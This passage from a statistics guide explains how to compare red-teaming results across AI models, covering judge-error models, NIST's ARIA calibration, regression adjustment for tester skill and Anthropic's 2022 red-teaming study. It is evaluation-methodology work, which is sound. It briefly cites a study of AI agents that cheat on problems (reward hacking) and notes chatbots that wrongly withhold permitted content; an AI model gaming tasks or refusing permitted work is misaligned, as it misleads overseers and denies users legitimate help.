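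The standard model also assumes that all judges are equally consistent and that each judge's severity stays the same. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes both assumptions and allows for tiredness, learning and the influence of whatever the judge rated just before. Evaluators can avoid some of these problems with less effort by shuffling all the models' transcripts into one queue. If they grade model A in the first week and model B in the second, any drift in severity will look like a difference between the models.

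The problem in the opening example, where the same judges raise more false alarms on B, is harder to correct. If every judge shares this tendency, the Rasch model will attribute it to B's responses and overestimate how harmful they are, an error that only gold-standard labels can reveal.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The Dawid-Skene model, first developed to infer patients' health status from medical records, assumes that each attempt either succeeded or failed, although nobody observes which. Each judge has a sensitivity, the share of unsafe responses the judge correctly flags, and a specificity, the share of safe responses the judge correctly passes.

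The model estimates these rates from the pattern of verdicts, without gold-standard labels. Three judges who all read the same transcripts can produce eight patterns of yes and no. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so only seven are free to vary. That is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the true failure rate and two rates for each judge. Two judges give only three free shares for five unknowns. An evaluator could make two judges suffice by assuming that their error rates are the same on both models, but the problem is that those rates may differ.

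The model can use these rates to weigh the votes. In the example with models A and B, suppose three judges with the same error rates read every transcript and make mistakes independently. If two say "success" and one says "failure", the attempt really succeeded 90% of the time on A, but only 51% of the time on B. A simple majority vote would count both cases as successes and report success rates of 20% for A and 24% for B, which only halves the false gap.

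The assumption that judges make mistakes independently is often wrong, because a confusing transcript can mislead all three at once. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) tested the model on dental X-rays rated by five dentists and sentence pairs rated by crowdworkers, and it failed to reproduce the patterns in the ratings. The only versions that passed gave each item its own difficulty and each rater separate rates for the two kinds of mistake. They also had to rule out a mirror-image solution in which every judge is usually wrong, since it can fit the verdicts just as well.

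The choice between the models depends on what the judges are asked. Whether a chatbot revealed a password has a definite answer, so the Dawid-Skene model suits it. How much an answer would help an attacker is a matter of degree, so the Rasch model is more natural, because it treats a severe judge as having a higher threshold rather than as being mistaken. Unlike a Rasch model that gives each judge only a severity, the Dawid-Skene model can also distinguish a careless judge, who makes many mistakes of both kinds, from a lenient one, who catches most failures but raises many false alarms. Neither model can detect an error that all the judges share.

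### What the models show about human and AI judges

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 17 AI systems, along with human-written summaries and the opening sentences of the articles, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three others tended to be severe. Among the AI systems, T5 had the highest raw average. After the reanalysis adjusted for how lenient or severe each rater was, two systems trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries.

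This shows that an adjustment can change a ranking, but the new ranking may not be the right one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to each source of summaries because they could not estimate a joint version. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so a score of 1 in one fit may not mean the same as a score of 1 in another. The size of the change is also surprising. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a severe rater should have lowered all 19 averages by similar amounts. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept.

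For AI judges, *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had a better foundation, a scale of hatefulness built from 11,143 people's ratings of social media comments. The study placed nine AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the same scale by having them rate 70 comments, each already rated by more than 200 people. All nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median human. Across a larger set of 33 AI models, the more capable ones tended to label comments as hateful less readily.

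A single severity figure doesn't show how ratings vary by question or question order, though. Relative to their overall severity, the AI models readily applied the general label "hate speech" but were generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly more severe. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next more hateful rating fell by almost half. An evaluator who rewrites an AI judge's instructions between two evaluations could therefore create an apparent difference between the models being tested.

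The AI judges' severity also changed with the group a comment attacked. For example, all nine rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale predicted. Sachdeva and Boudol studied comments written by people, so it is unclear how far these results apply to judging AI responses. But if a judge's severity can depend on who a comment is about, it may also depend on a model's writing style, which would produce the unequal false alarms in the opening example.

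The study also gives an example of judges agreeing with each other while using a scale inconsistently. On the question about violence, the AI judges agreed well (0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa), but a higher step on the five-point scale did not always require a more hateful comment.

Checking an AI judge only on cases that people find easy or hard can also mislead. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by people and by 17 AI judges. They called a case hard if its ratings were far from the Rasch model's predictions after adjusting for the judges' severity. Quality estimates from the three human experts and the seven largest AI judges had a correlation of 0.69, but the two groups' difficulty measures had a correlation of only 0.09.

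The AI judges had particular trouble deciding whether a summary was consistent with its article, while people had more trouble judging coherence. All 17 AI judges were small models that the researchers could run themselves, so stronger ones may behave differently. Still, an evaluator who sends experts only the cases that confuse people may miss the ones that confuse the AI judge. Collecting gold-standard labels for a random sample of cases avoids this problem.

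### Calibration in the ARIA pilot

Calibrating judges usually means training them on shared examples, comparing their verdicts and clarifying the judging rules where the verdicts differ. NIST planned a process like this for the ARIA pilot, in which testers tried to make chatbots break their rules. *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, Amironesei's slides for the programme, describes training for the annotators, a round of feedback and calibration to refine the process, and a second level of review.

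Clear rules were especially important because a tester could succeed without getting the application to release prohibited content. Under NIST's definition, an application violated its guardrails if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. A chatbot that refused to discuss a television series at all could therefore fail, and an annotator who looked only for spoilers would miss the failure.

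Calibration here concerned the annotators' judgments, not the AI applications. NIST published two sets of answers to the question of whether a guardrail violation had occurred:

| Answer | Non-calibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | none listed |
| Not reached, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | none listed |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

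Among the yes-or-no answers, the share of violations is 29% in the non-calibrated set and 18% in the calibrated one. The tables don't give the unit of the 267 calibrated answers or match them to the earlier 964, so the difference doesn't establish that calibration made the annotators more cautious.

Four annotators produced the 964 annotations, but the pilot had only 508 annotated dialogues, so many dialogues must appear more than once. If the calibrated set has one answer per dialogue, and dialogues with violations tended to receive more annotations, the share would fall even if no annotator changed their mind. The share also depends on how unanswered questions are treated. If neither the 223 cases where annotators never reached the question nor the 111 undecided cases involved a violation, the non-calibrated share is 19%, almost the same as the calibrated one.

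To measure the effect of calibration, NIST would need to follow the same dialogues through both stages and count how many answers changed from yes to no and from no to yes. Counting these changes separately for each application would show whether calibration had changed how the applications compared.

The pilot also allows a rough comparison of testers with annotators. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, converted both groups' answers to a risk scale from 0 to 10 for three of the applications, using data from 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions across all forms of testing. In the red-teaming sessions, the scores that NIST lists for the two most similar questions are:

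| Application | Annotators on guardrail violations | Testers on successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A (travel planning) | 3.87 | 1.98 |
| B (television spoilers) | 5.40 | 3.13 |
| C (meal planning) | 4.24 | 1.89 |

The annotators' scores are higher than the testers' for all three applications, and C looks riskier than A to the annotators but slightly safer to the testers. This doesn't prove that the testers missed violations, because they reported a count of attacks while the annotators chose from a list of answers. Greenberg and colleagues also advise against ranking the applications, since the scores have no measure of uncertainty and each application had a different task.

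A separate group of ordinary users tried the applications without attacking them. For the television chatbot, their score for seeing spoilers was 0, while the annotators' score for guardrail violations in such sessions was 3.26. Some of this gap may come from the definition, because the users answered a question about spoilers, not withheld information. Users who hadn't seen the series may also have failed to recognise a spoiler, since people need the relevant knowledge to judge well whether secret information has leaked.

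### Disagreement about values

Error correction assumes there is a right answer. Some researchers object that disagreement over what is offensive or harmful often reflects real differences in values, which a majority vote or a statistical model would erase. *Consistency is Key* (2023) separates these differences from disagreement caused by difficulty, ambiguity or carelessness, and proposes asking the same person to judge the same item again. If two judges disagree but each gives the same answer a month later, they probably hold different standards. If the judges contradict their own earlier answers, the rules are probably unclear or the judges are not paying attention.

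Whose verdict to use depends on the question being judged. Experts should decide whether a set of instructions would produce a working explosive, and polling more members of the public would not improve the answer. But whether a joke demeans a minority depends partly on who is asked, so the evaluator has to specify a population of judges as well as a population of testers, and use the same population of judges for every model.

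The evaluator also has to decide how to combine the judges' verdicts. Suppose two models each give 100 responses. All judges call 20 of model A's responses harmful and the rest safe. For model B, 40% of judges call 50 of the responses harmful, and all judges call the rest safe.

| Rule for counting harmful responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of judges who object | 20% | 20% |
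| Most of a large panel objects | 20% | 0% |
| At least one of three random judges objects | 20% | 39% |

None of these rows contains a judging error. The average best estimates how often a randomly chosen user would object to a response, but the last row is more useful to a developer who wants to avoid offending a sizeable minority. An evaluator who keeps each judge's verdict, not just the panel's decision, can report all three.

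## Removing tester differences by regression

Even when the judges apply one standard, the models may have faced different testers. The evaluator could compare total successes directly if every tester made the same number of attempts on every model, but testers skip models, drop out or spend most of their time on one target. Regression can often correct for this afterwards by estimating how much the models, testers and tasks each contribute to success.

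The basic model adds three effects on the log-odds scale:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = model effect + tester effect + task effect

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the terms are:

- the model effect, which is the log-odds of success when an average tester tries an average task, so a higher value means a weaker model
- the tester effect, which is zero for an average tester and positive for a skilled one
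- the task effect, which is positive for easy tasks and negative for hard ones.

Suppose model A has an effect of −1.5, a skilled tester has an effect of 0.9 and a hard task has an effect of −0.5. These add up to −1.1, which corresponds to a 25% chance of success. If model B's effect is −1.0, the same tester has a 35% chance on the same task. Because the two model effects differ by 0.5, the odds of success are about 1.65 times as high (e^0.5) against B for every tester and task. The regression assumes this ratio is constant, which is wrong if some testers are unusually good at attacking one model.

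### Adjusting the expert and novice table

In the invented table of experts and novices, the testers' odds of breaking the model were 22 to 78 for B and 34 to 66 for A. The raw odds ratio of B to A is 0.55, which makes B look much harder to break. Within each group, however, B was easier to break, with an odds ratio of 1.50 for experts and 1.59 for novices.

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the two groups' ratios without mixing experts with novices. For each group, it multiplies B's successes by A's failures, and B's failures by A's successes, then divides both products by the group's total attempts:

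- Experts: 10 × 48 / 100 = 4.80 and 10 × 32 / 100 = 3.20
- Novices: 12 × 18 / 100 = 2.16 and 68 × 2 / 100 = 1.36

The adjusted odds ratio is (4.80 + 2.16) / (3.20 + 1.36), or about 1.53, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.5. The adjustment removes the false reversal, but the evaluator still cannot tell from these data which model is weaker. If the ratio stayed at 1.53, the evaluator would need almost 800 attempts in the same proportions, rather than 200, for the interval to exclude 1.

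Part of this uncertainty comes from the lopsided assignment, which left only 20 expert attempts on B and 20 novice attempts on A. If each group had made 50 attempts on each model, the standard error of the log odds ratio would have been 0.34 instead of 0.43. Reaching 0.34 with the lopsided assignment would take about 60% more attempts.

The interval is also too narrow if a few people made many of the attempts, because the method treats every attempt within a group as independent. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study of AI agents that cheat on problems instead of solving them, shows how large this effect can be. Each condition had 360 runs, 40 on each of nine problems, and results on the same problem were similar. For comparisons that depend on the choice of problems, the 360 runs were worth only about 27 independent ones. The study therefore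 used a regression with a term for each problem as its main analysis and Mantel-Haenszel only as a check.

Testers can cause the same problem. Suppose ten people each made 20 attempts on a single model, and results from the same person had a correlation of 0.1 even among people of the same skill level. The variance would be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the interval for the adjusted ratio would widen to about 0.4 to 6.3.

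### Comparing testers only with themselves

Dividing testers into experts and novices leaves differences within each group. A fixed-effects regression gives every tester a separate term, so it compares each person's results on one model only with the same person's results on another. This removes the effects of any tester traits that stay constant, including traits nobody measured.

Suppose 30 testers each make one attempt on A and one on B:

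| Result | Testers |
|---|---|
| Succeeds only on B | 12 |
| Succeeds only on A | 6 |
| Succeeds on both | 5 |
| Succeeds on neither | 7 |

For any tester, the chance of succeeding only on B divided by the chance of succeeding only on A equals the odds ratio of B to A. The tester effect appears in both chances and cancels. Twelve testers succeeded only on B and 6 only on A, so the estimated odds ratio is 12 / 6 = 2, with a 95% interval from about 0.75 to 5.3. Statisticians call this conditional logistic regression. Mantel-Haenszel gives the same answer here if each tester is a separate group.

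If an evaluator instead runs an ordinary logistic regression with 30 tester terms, the odds ratio will be 4. With only two attempts per person, the tester terms fit the noise so closely that they exaggerate the difference between the models. This error shrinks as each tester makes more attempts, but conditional logistic regression avoids it even when attempts are few.

The 12 testers who succeeded on both models or neither don't affect the ratio of 2. A tester who always succeeds could have any very high level of skill, and one who never succeeds could have any very low level, so their results don't show how the odds differ between the models. These testers still matter for other questions, such as predicting how many attacks will succeed. The success rate was 20 percentage points higher on B than on A across all 30 testers, but 33 points higher among the 18 whose results differed, so a developer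 making that prediction shouldn't use the larger figure.

When every outcome in a group is zero, the regression can't estimate some comparisons. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested teams built from 13 language models under two conditions. Teams from ten of the models never succeeded under either condition, so the data contain no information about how the conditions changed those models' odds of success.

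A related problem, called separation, arises if nobody breaks one model but some people break another. The estimated odds ratio is then infinite or zero, however few attempts the testers made. Zhang and colleagues planned for this in their study of biology novices by switching to a penalised regression, which discourages extreme estimates. The penalty makes the estimate finite, but if nobody has broken a model, the estimate depends heavily on the penalty. The evaluator should also report the upper limit on the model's success rate.

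### Pulling estimates towards the average

A random-effects regression assumes that the testers come from a larger population whose skills follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve on the log-odds scale. It estimates how much skill varies across that population, rather than estimating each person's skill separately, and uses that spread to interpret each person's results. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) had 100 people each work with four types of AI partner and used this approach to compare the partners within individuals without fitting 100 separate baselines.

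The method pulls each tester's estimate towards the average, an effect called shrinkage. On the percentage scale, the share of a tester's apparent advantage that remains is:

tester variance / (tester variance + chance variance / number of attempts)

With the variances from the earlier comparison of nested and crossed designs, this is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.1875 / 20), or about 0.71. If the average tester succeeds 30% of the time and one person succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, the estimate of that person's true rate is 44%, lower than the observed 50%. If the person had instead succeeded in two of four attempts, the estimate would be about 36%.

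Shrinkage keeps a lucky tester from looking like an expert, and it gives sensible estimates for people who always or never succeed. It also suits evaluators who want their results to apply to people they didn't recruit. Mobility Engineering Tech describes a similar use in defence testing, where random effects account for good and bad days while letting the results apply beyond the days tested.

In the study of AI partners, however, the researchers warned that skill might not follow the assumed bell curve, because pilot data suggested that people tended to succeed either consistently or rarely. Red teaming could show the same pattern if a few people know a technique that works and the rest do not.

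Random effects also make it necessary to distinguish the average tester's success rate from the average rate across all testers. If the average tester has a 10% chance of success against a model, and tester effects have a standard deviation of 2, the average rate across all testers is about 20%, because the most skilled testers raise the average more than the least skilled lower it. The *Moral Hazard* study reports its estimated changes for an average case and warns that they are not population averages. Zhang and colleagues instead averaged over the estimated distribution. Evaluators should state which of the two they report.

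### When skill is related to assignment

The more serious assumption is that a tester's skill is unrelated to which models the tester attacks. This is reasonable if testers are assigned to models at random. The assumption is false if strong testers choose the model with the toughest reputation, and a random-effects regression will then remove only part of the bias.

The invented table shows how much can remain. Suppose that five experts each made 16 attempts on A and 4 on B, while five novices each made 4 on A and 16 on B. To keep the arithmetic simple, these estimates use a regression on percentages rather than log-odds:

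| Method | Estimated success rate on B minus A |
|---|---|
| Ignoring testers | −12 points |
| Random effects | about +1 point |
| Random effects, with ten times as many attempts per tester | about +6.5 points |
| Fixed effects | +7.5 points |
| Random effects, plus each tester's share of attempts on B | +7.5 points |

The random-effects estimate makes the models look nearly equal, even though it uses the correct spread of skill. The method assumes that testers' skill is unrelated to which model they were assigned, so it attributes some of the skill gap between people who mostly attacked A and people who mostly attacked B to the models. More attempts per tester reduce the problem because each person's skill can be estimated more precisely.

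The table's last row is a compromise that the economist Yair Mundlak proposed in 1978. The regression keeps its random effects but also includes an average for each tester, which here is the share of that person's attempts made on B. With two models, this gives exactly the fixed-effects estimate of the gap in a regression on percentages, and approximately that estimate in a regression on log-odds. With more models, the evaluator needs to include a share for each model except one.

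The extra term also shows whether skill was related to assignment. In this example its coefficient is −54 points, so even against the same model, people who spent all their attempts on B would have a success rate 54 points lower than people who spent none there. A coefficient near zero, with a narrow interval, would support using ordinary random effects.

In a fully balanced crossed design, every tester has the same shares, so all of these methods estimate the same gap. In a nested design, the share is always 0 or 1 and exactly matches the choice of model, so the compromise fails. A fixed-effects regression fails too, because no tester has results on both models.

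### Lessons from workers and firms

Labour economists have spent decades on the same problem. A company may pay high wages because it is generous or because it employs people who would earn well anywhere. In 1999, John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis separated the two explanations by following workers who changed jobs. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) explains the method, which treats the logarithm of a wage as the sum of a worker effect, a firm effect, the effects of measured characteristics, and chance. In safety evaluations, testers correspond to workers and the models they attack to firms.

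The separation can make a large difference. In US data for 2007 to 2013 that Bonhomme and colleagues cite, differences between firms' average pay made up 39% of the variance in log earnings, but firms' own effects on pay accounted for only 10%. Much of the rest reflected which workers the firms employed and the tendency of high earners to work at high-paying firms.

Economists can estimate how firms differ in their effect on pay only from workers who change firms. If nobody enters or leaves a company, economists cannot tell whether high pay there comes from the workers or the company. Two firms can still be compared if no worker has moved directly between them. If some workers have moved between firms 1 and 3, and others between firms 2 and 3, the economist can estimate how firms 1 and 2 each differ from firm 3 and subtract one difference from the other.

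Firms joined by such links, directly or through other firms, form a connected set. An evaluator can find the equivalent set in red-teaming data by starting with one tester, adding every model that person attacked, then adding everyone else who attacked those models, and repeating the process with the new testers until the set stops growing. No chain of testers connects the models in the set to any models outside it. If ten people attack only A and B, and ten others attack only C and D, there are two sets, and one more person who attacks both B and C would join them.

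Jochmans and Weidner (2016) point out in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* that each disconnected set needs its own zero point. The difference between model effects from two such sets is therefore meaningless. Some software still prints a number because it automatically drops a term to make the calculation work.

Random effects produce an estimate even for disconnected models. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) notes that the method can use the whole network, but biases the estimates by pulling every effect towards the overall average. For disconnected models, the comparison depends entirely on the assumption that their testers were equally skilled on average. That assumption may be acceptable if testers were randomly assigned, but not if they chose their own models.

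### When only a few testers link the models

A single link between two models makes a comparison possible but imprecise. Suppose 50 testers each make 20 attempts on every model they attack. Twenty-four attack only A, 24 attack only B, and two attack both. A fixed-effects regression estimates the gap between A and B only from the two testers who attacked both. With the variances from the earlier design example, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. Recruiting another 1,000 testers who each attack one model would not reduce it, but having ten testers attack both models instead of two would cut it to about 10 points.

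If the evaluator assigned the testers at random, a random-effects regression can also use the other 48 testers, which reduces the margin of error to about 9 points. Without random assignment, the extra precision may only make a biased estimate look reliable.

Jochmans and Weidner measure how easily a network would split into disconnected parts if some links were removed. In the example with 50 testers, removing 40 of the 1,040 attempts would be enough to split the models into disconnected groups. They found a similar weakness in data on elementary school teachers in North Carolina, where the usual approximate standard errors for estimates of how much individual teachers improved test scores were about 40% too small on average. Estimates from a large dataset can therefore seem more precise than they are if its parts are barely connected.

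Weak links also distort estimates of how much testers differ, a problem economists call limited-mobility bias. Errors in the individual estimates increase the apparent spread even when they average out. In the running example, true success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, but the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 18 points after 20 attempts each and about 24 after five. An evaluator who treated the observed spread as the true spread would overestimate the importance of tester skill.

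The same errors can hide the tendency of strong testers to attack weak models, or make strong testers appear to avoid them. If a tester who links models A and B by attacking both is lucky against B, the regression will overestimate B's weakness. It will then underestimate the skill of everyone who attacked only B, because they seem to have had an easier target. Errors in the estimates of model weakness and tester skill therefore tend to go in opposite directions.

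These biases are large in wage data. Bonhomme and colleagues compare estimates for five countries before and after correcting for them. The share of wage variation due to firms ranged from 12% to 24% before the correction and from 5% to 17% after it. The share due to high earners working at high-paying firms was negative in three countries before the correction and positive in all five after it.

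The guide recommends removing some of the movers at random and plotting how the result changes. An evaluator can do the same with testers who attacked more than one model. If the estimated spread of skill grows steadily as more of these testers are removed, the original estimate was probably too large. Corrections can then remove much of the bias. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) studies another remedy for sparse networks, a penalty that shrinks the estimated effects. Bonhomme and colleagues note that comparisons between the averages of large groups are less vulnerable to limited-mobility bias, because the errors tend to cancel.

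Even with good connections, the method assumes that people don't move because of temporary good or bad luck. A tester who gives up on model A after an unlucky hour breaks this assumption, and a tester term doesn't correct for it because the tester's skill hasn't changed. The standard wage model also assumes that a previous employer has no effect on current wages, which corresponds to assuming no carry-over from one target model to the next.

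The assumption that worker and firm effects add up has mixed support. Bonhomme and colleagues report that it approximated the overall variation in Swedish wages reasonably well, but the same data also showed interactions between workers and firms. Other studies found that a firm's effect on wages differed between men and women. An evaluator who suspects that model effects similarly differ between expert and novice testers can estimate them separately for each group, provided that both groups attacked every model.

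### Anthropic's adjustment for tester ability

The 2022 study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* is an early example of this kind of regression in AI safety. It used 324 crowdworkers, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30.

The 12 systems covered three sizes of each of four model types: a plain language model, one with example conversations in its prompt to encourage good behaviour, one that selected the least harmful of several responses, and one trained with human feedback. Despite the random assignment, the systems received very different numbers of attacks, such as 17,739 for the largest prompted model and 1,151 for the smallest plain one.

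Models trained with human feedback became harder to break as they got larger, as measured by an automated harmlessness score, while the other types showed no such trend. Prompted models were about as hard to break as plain ones. Models that selected their responses were the hardest to break by the testers' own ratings, although at the largest size their harmlessness scores were similar to those of models trained with human feedback.

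To check these results, Anthropic considered three possible confounds: the testers' ability, how harmful their intentions were and which platform they came from. It fitted a linear regression to each of the two outcomes, the tester's rating from 0 to 4 and the lowest harmlessness score in the conversation:

outcome = type + size + type × size + intent + platform + tester's random effect

The type × size term lets the effect of size differ between types, which the main finding requires. Anthropic measured intent by the harmlessness score of a short plan that testers wrote before each attack. Testers did not know which system they would face, so that system could not have influenced the plan. The score may be rough, because Anthropic trained the scoring program on AI responses rather than people's plans.

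The main results held after the adjustment. Some testers were much more effective than others, but this did not explain the differences between the systems. Random assignment makes that result believable, but the paper does not report the adjusted coefficients, so readers cannot see how much the adjustment changed the estimates.

The tester term also removes differences in how generously people rated their own success, as long as each person was equally generous to every system. But it cannot separate generosity from skill, so a high tester effect on the self-ratings might reflect either.

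The regression gives each tester one overall level of ability, so it does not correct for testers who were especially good at attacking one type of system. The 50 busiest testers dominate the comparisons, and if their strengths were unusual, the results may not apply to other testers. Zhang and colleagues' model for their biology study had an option that addresses this problem by estimating a separate effect of AI help for each participant. The equivalent here would let the gap between systems vary from tester to tester.

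The study ran from November 2021 to June 2022, and the two types with stronger safeguards relied on data from earlier attacks on the prompted models, so testers cannot have been choosing blindly among all 12 systems from the start. A tester effect corrects for changes in who took part, but not for people improving with practice. If testers improved, later systems would look weaker than they were, and the study may understate the benefit of their safeguards.

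A linear regression describes the ratings poorly. They had peaks at 0 and 4, so an average of 2 could mean that half the attacks failed completely and half succeeded completely. The regression also treats a rise from 0 to 1 as equal to a rise from 3 to 4, and it can predict impossible ratings below 0 or above 4.

With so many attacks, the linear regression is probably adequate for comparing average ratings. It is less reliable for judging whether model size matters more for one type of model than another, because the answer can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. If a larger size halved the odds of a successful attack for every type, a linear regression would still show a smaller effect for types that testers rarely broke. This concern applies less to the harmlessness score, which has no such peaks at its ends.

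Other researchers could check much of this with the public data, which include each tester's rating, platform and anonymous identifier, along with the system's type and size. There are 319 identifiers, numbered 0 to 318, five fewer than the 324 workers in the paper. Researchers could count ratings of 3 or 4 as successes, as Anthropic did when it measured agreement between reviewers, and then fit logistic regressions with fixed and random tester effects. The documented fields do not include the date of each attack, so it would be harder to test whether testers improved with practice.

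No published re-analysis by tester identifier seems to exist. *STAR* (2024), a study of a more structured approach to red teaming, reused Anthropic's attacks to compare their themes with those in other collections, not to compare testers.

### Current tools

Two recent frameworks make regressions of this kind easier to apply to AI evaluations, but neither was designed for human testers. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The method estimates effects for models, subject areas and tasks together, and it pulls estimates for groups with little data towards the average, as random effects do. Its examples use automated tests, and Luettgau and colleagues mention red teaming only as a future use, suggesting that its results could be predicted from automated ones. According to its documentation, the software is designed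 for logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool.

An explanation of related models, also by UK AISI, includes a term for the grader, who may be human but is not a tester. The models could also include a tester term if the evaluator had recorded who made each attempt.

The settings in the *HiBayES* examples are too narrow for that term. *HiBayES* is Bayesian, so the evaluator has to state in advance how large each kind of difference is likely to be. In the examples that compare subject areas, the expected spread is usually below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the experts and novices in the invented table have effects of about +0.9 and −0.9. With only a few attempts per person, such a narrow expectation would pull their effects close to zero and leave much of the bias in place.

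The framework's test for equivalence is also risky with small samples. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies inside the other's. In the invented table, novices succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts on A and 12 of 80 on B, which gives intervals of roughly 3% to 30% and 9% to 24%. B's interval lies inside A's, but only because A has so few attempts. Novices' odds of success against B could be anywhere from a third to nearly eight times their odds against A. The evaluator should instead decide beforehand how small a difference would count as equivalent, then calculate an interval for the difference between the models.

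NIST has published similar guidance in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which applies random-effects logistic regression to 22 language models on three benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions. The report covers benchmark questions rather than people trying to break a model, but its central distinction also applies to their results. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all the similar questions that someone could have asked. The second estimate has a wider interval because it allows for the choice of questions.

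Fixed tester effects are suitable when a red-teaming score is meant to describe only the people who took part. If the score is meant to describe the population they came from, random effects can account for the choice of testers, but only if those testers resemble the population and the regression allows the gap between models to vary from tester to tester.

The NIST approach can also separate variation between tries at the same question from variation between questions. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, but their answers varied more between tries on one set, and their performance varied more between questions on the other. The same analysis of red-teaming data could distinguish a model that a few people break every time from one that everybody breaks occasionally, even if the average success rate is the same.

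## Placing testers, tasks and models on one scale

The regressions above adjust for tester skill. Item response models use nearly the same equations to measure it, placing every tester, task and target model on one scale. Researchers in educational testing developed these models to compare pupils who had sat different exams, which is much like comparing AI models that faced different testers.

### The Rasch model

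The simplest item response model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, rests on one assumption about odds. If one tester's odds of success are seven times another's against one target model, they are seven times as high against every other model and on every task. Tester, model and task then each multiply the odds by a fixed amount, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and subtraction:

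ln(p / (1 − p)) = tester skill − model resistance − task difficulty

This is the additive regression from before with two signs reversed, so that higher numbers mean a stronger model and a harder task.

Suppose a task has a difficulty of 0 and a model has a resistance of 2. A tester with a skill of 1 has log-odds of 1 − 2 − 0 = −1, or a 27% chance of success. A tester with a skill of −1 has log-odds of −3, or about a 5% chance. On a task with a difficulty of 1, their chances fall to 12% and 2%, but the first tester's odds are still about 7.4 times (e²) the second's.

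Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, also proves that if everyone tries the same tasks on the same models, a tester's total number of successes contains all the information about that tester's skill. For example, if a tester solves exactly one of two tasks with difficulties of 0 and 2, the odds are 7.4 to 1 that it was the easier one. Those odds are the same for experts and novices, so knowing which task the tester solved adds no information about their skill.

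With complete data, the Rasch model ranks testers exactly as their totals do. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 250 security tasks, every agent tried every task four times, so the estimated abilities put the agents in the same order as their success rates. The model also placed agents and tasks on the same scale, which showed that 66 tasks were hard enough for even the strongest agent to fail more often than not.

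### When skill matters more against some models

The two-parameter model drops the assumption that skill matters equally everywhere. It multiplies the difference by a discrimination, a, which can vary between tasks or between target models:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × (skill − resistance − difficulty)

The table shows the chance of success against three models that all have a resistance of 2, on a task with a difficulty of 0.

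| Tester's skill | Discrimination 0.5 | Discrimination 1 | Discrimination 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 3 | 62% | 73% | 88% |

The first model is the easiest to break for the weakest tester but the hardest for the strongest, which a single resistance figure would not show. In the earlier invented example, testers of any skill could break one model 5% of the time. The equation can reproduce that only with a discrimination close to zero and a very large resistance to keep the rate at 5%. The model that one tester in ten always broke has a very high discrimination.

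Researchers disagree about whether to allow for discrimination. In the Rasch tradition, as Sachdeva and Boudol describe it, the data should fit the statistical model, and a poor fit points to a problem with the questions, the raters or the thing being measured. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, critics reply that discarding questions to make the data fit throws away real information. The critics have the better case in safety testing, because an evaluator can't drop an AI model that a developer wants to release the way an exam board can drop a question that fits badly, and it matters whether only experts can break that AI model.

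### Fixing the zero

Adding 1 to every tester's skill and 1 to every model's resistance leaves all the predictions unchanged. So does adding 1 to every resistance and subtracting 1 from every difficulty. The data therefore determine only differences between testers, between models and between tasks, and the evaluator has to choose the zero points. One way is to set the average task difficulty and the resistance of one reference model, the anchor, to zero. In the two-parameter model, the evaluator also has to fix the unit, because doubling all the skills, resistances and difficulties while halving the discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged.

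The resulting scale has an arbitrary zero, like degrees Celsius, so a model with a resistance of 4 is not twice as strong as one with a resistance of 2. In the Rasch model, however, a gap of 2 always means the same ratio of odds.

If two campaigns set their zero points separately, their scales are unrelated. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) rates versions of AI models from head-to-head comparisons. It fixes one reference rating at zero in each set of contestants and warns that ratings from different sets "cannot simply be subtracted".

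### Equating two campaigns

Putting separate campaigns on a common scale is called equating, and it depends on what they share. With human testers, some links that look adequate are not:

| Shared by both campaigns | Can the evaluator compare their models? |
|---|---|
| At least one target model | Yes, if that model has not become easier or harder to attack |
| Testers and tasks | Yes, if the testers' skill has not changed |
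| Tasks only | No, because one team may be more skilled |
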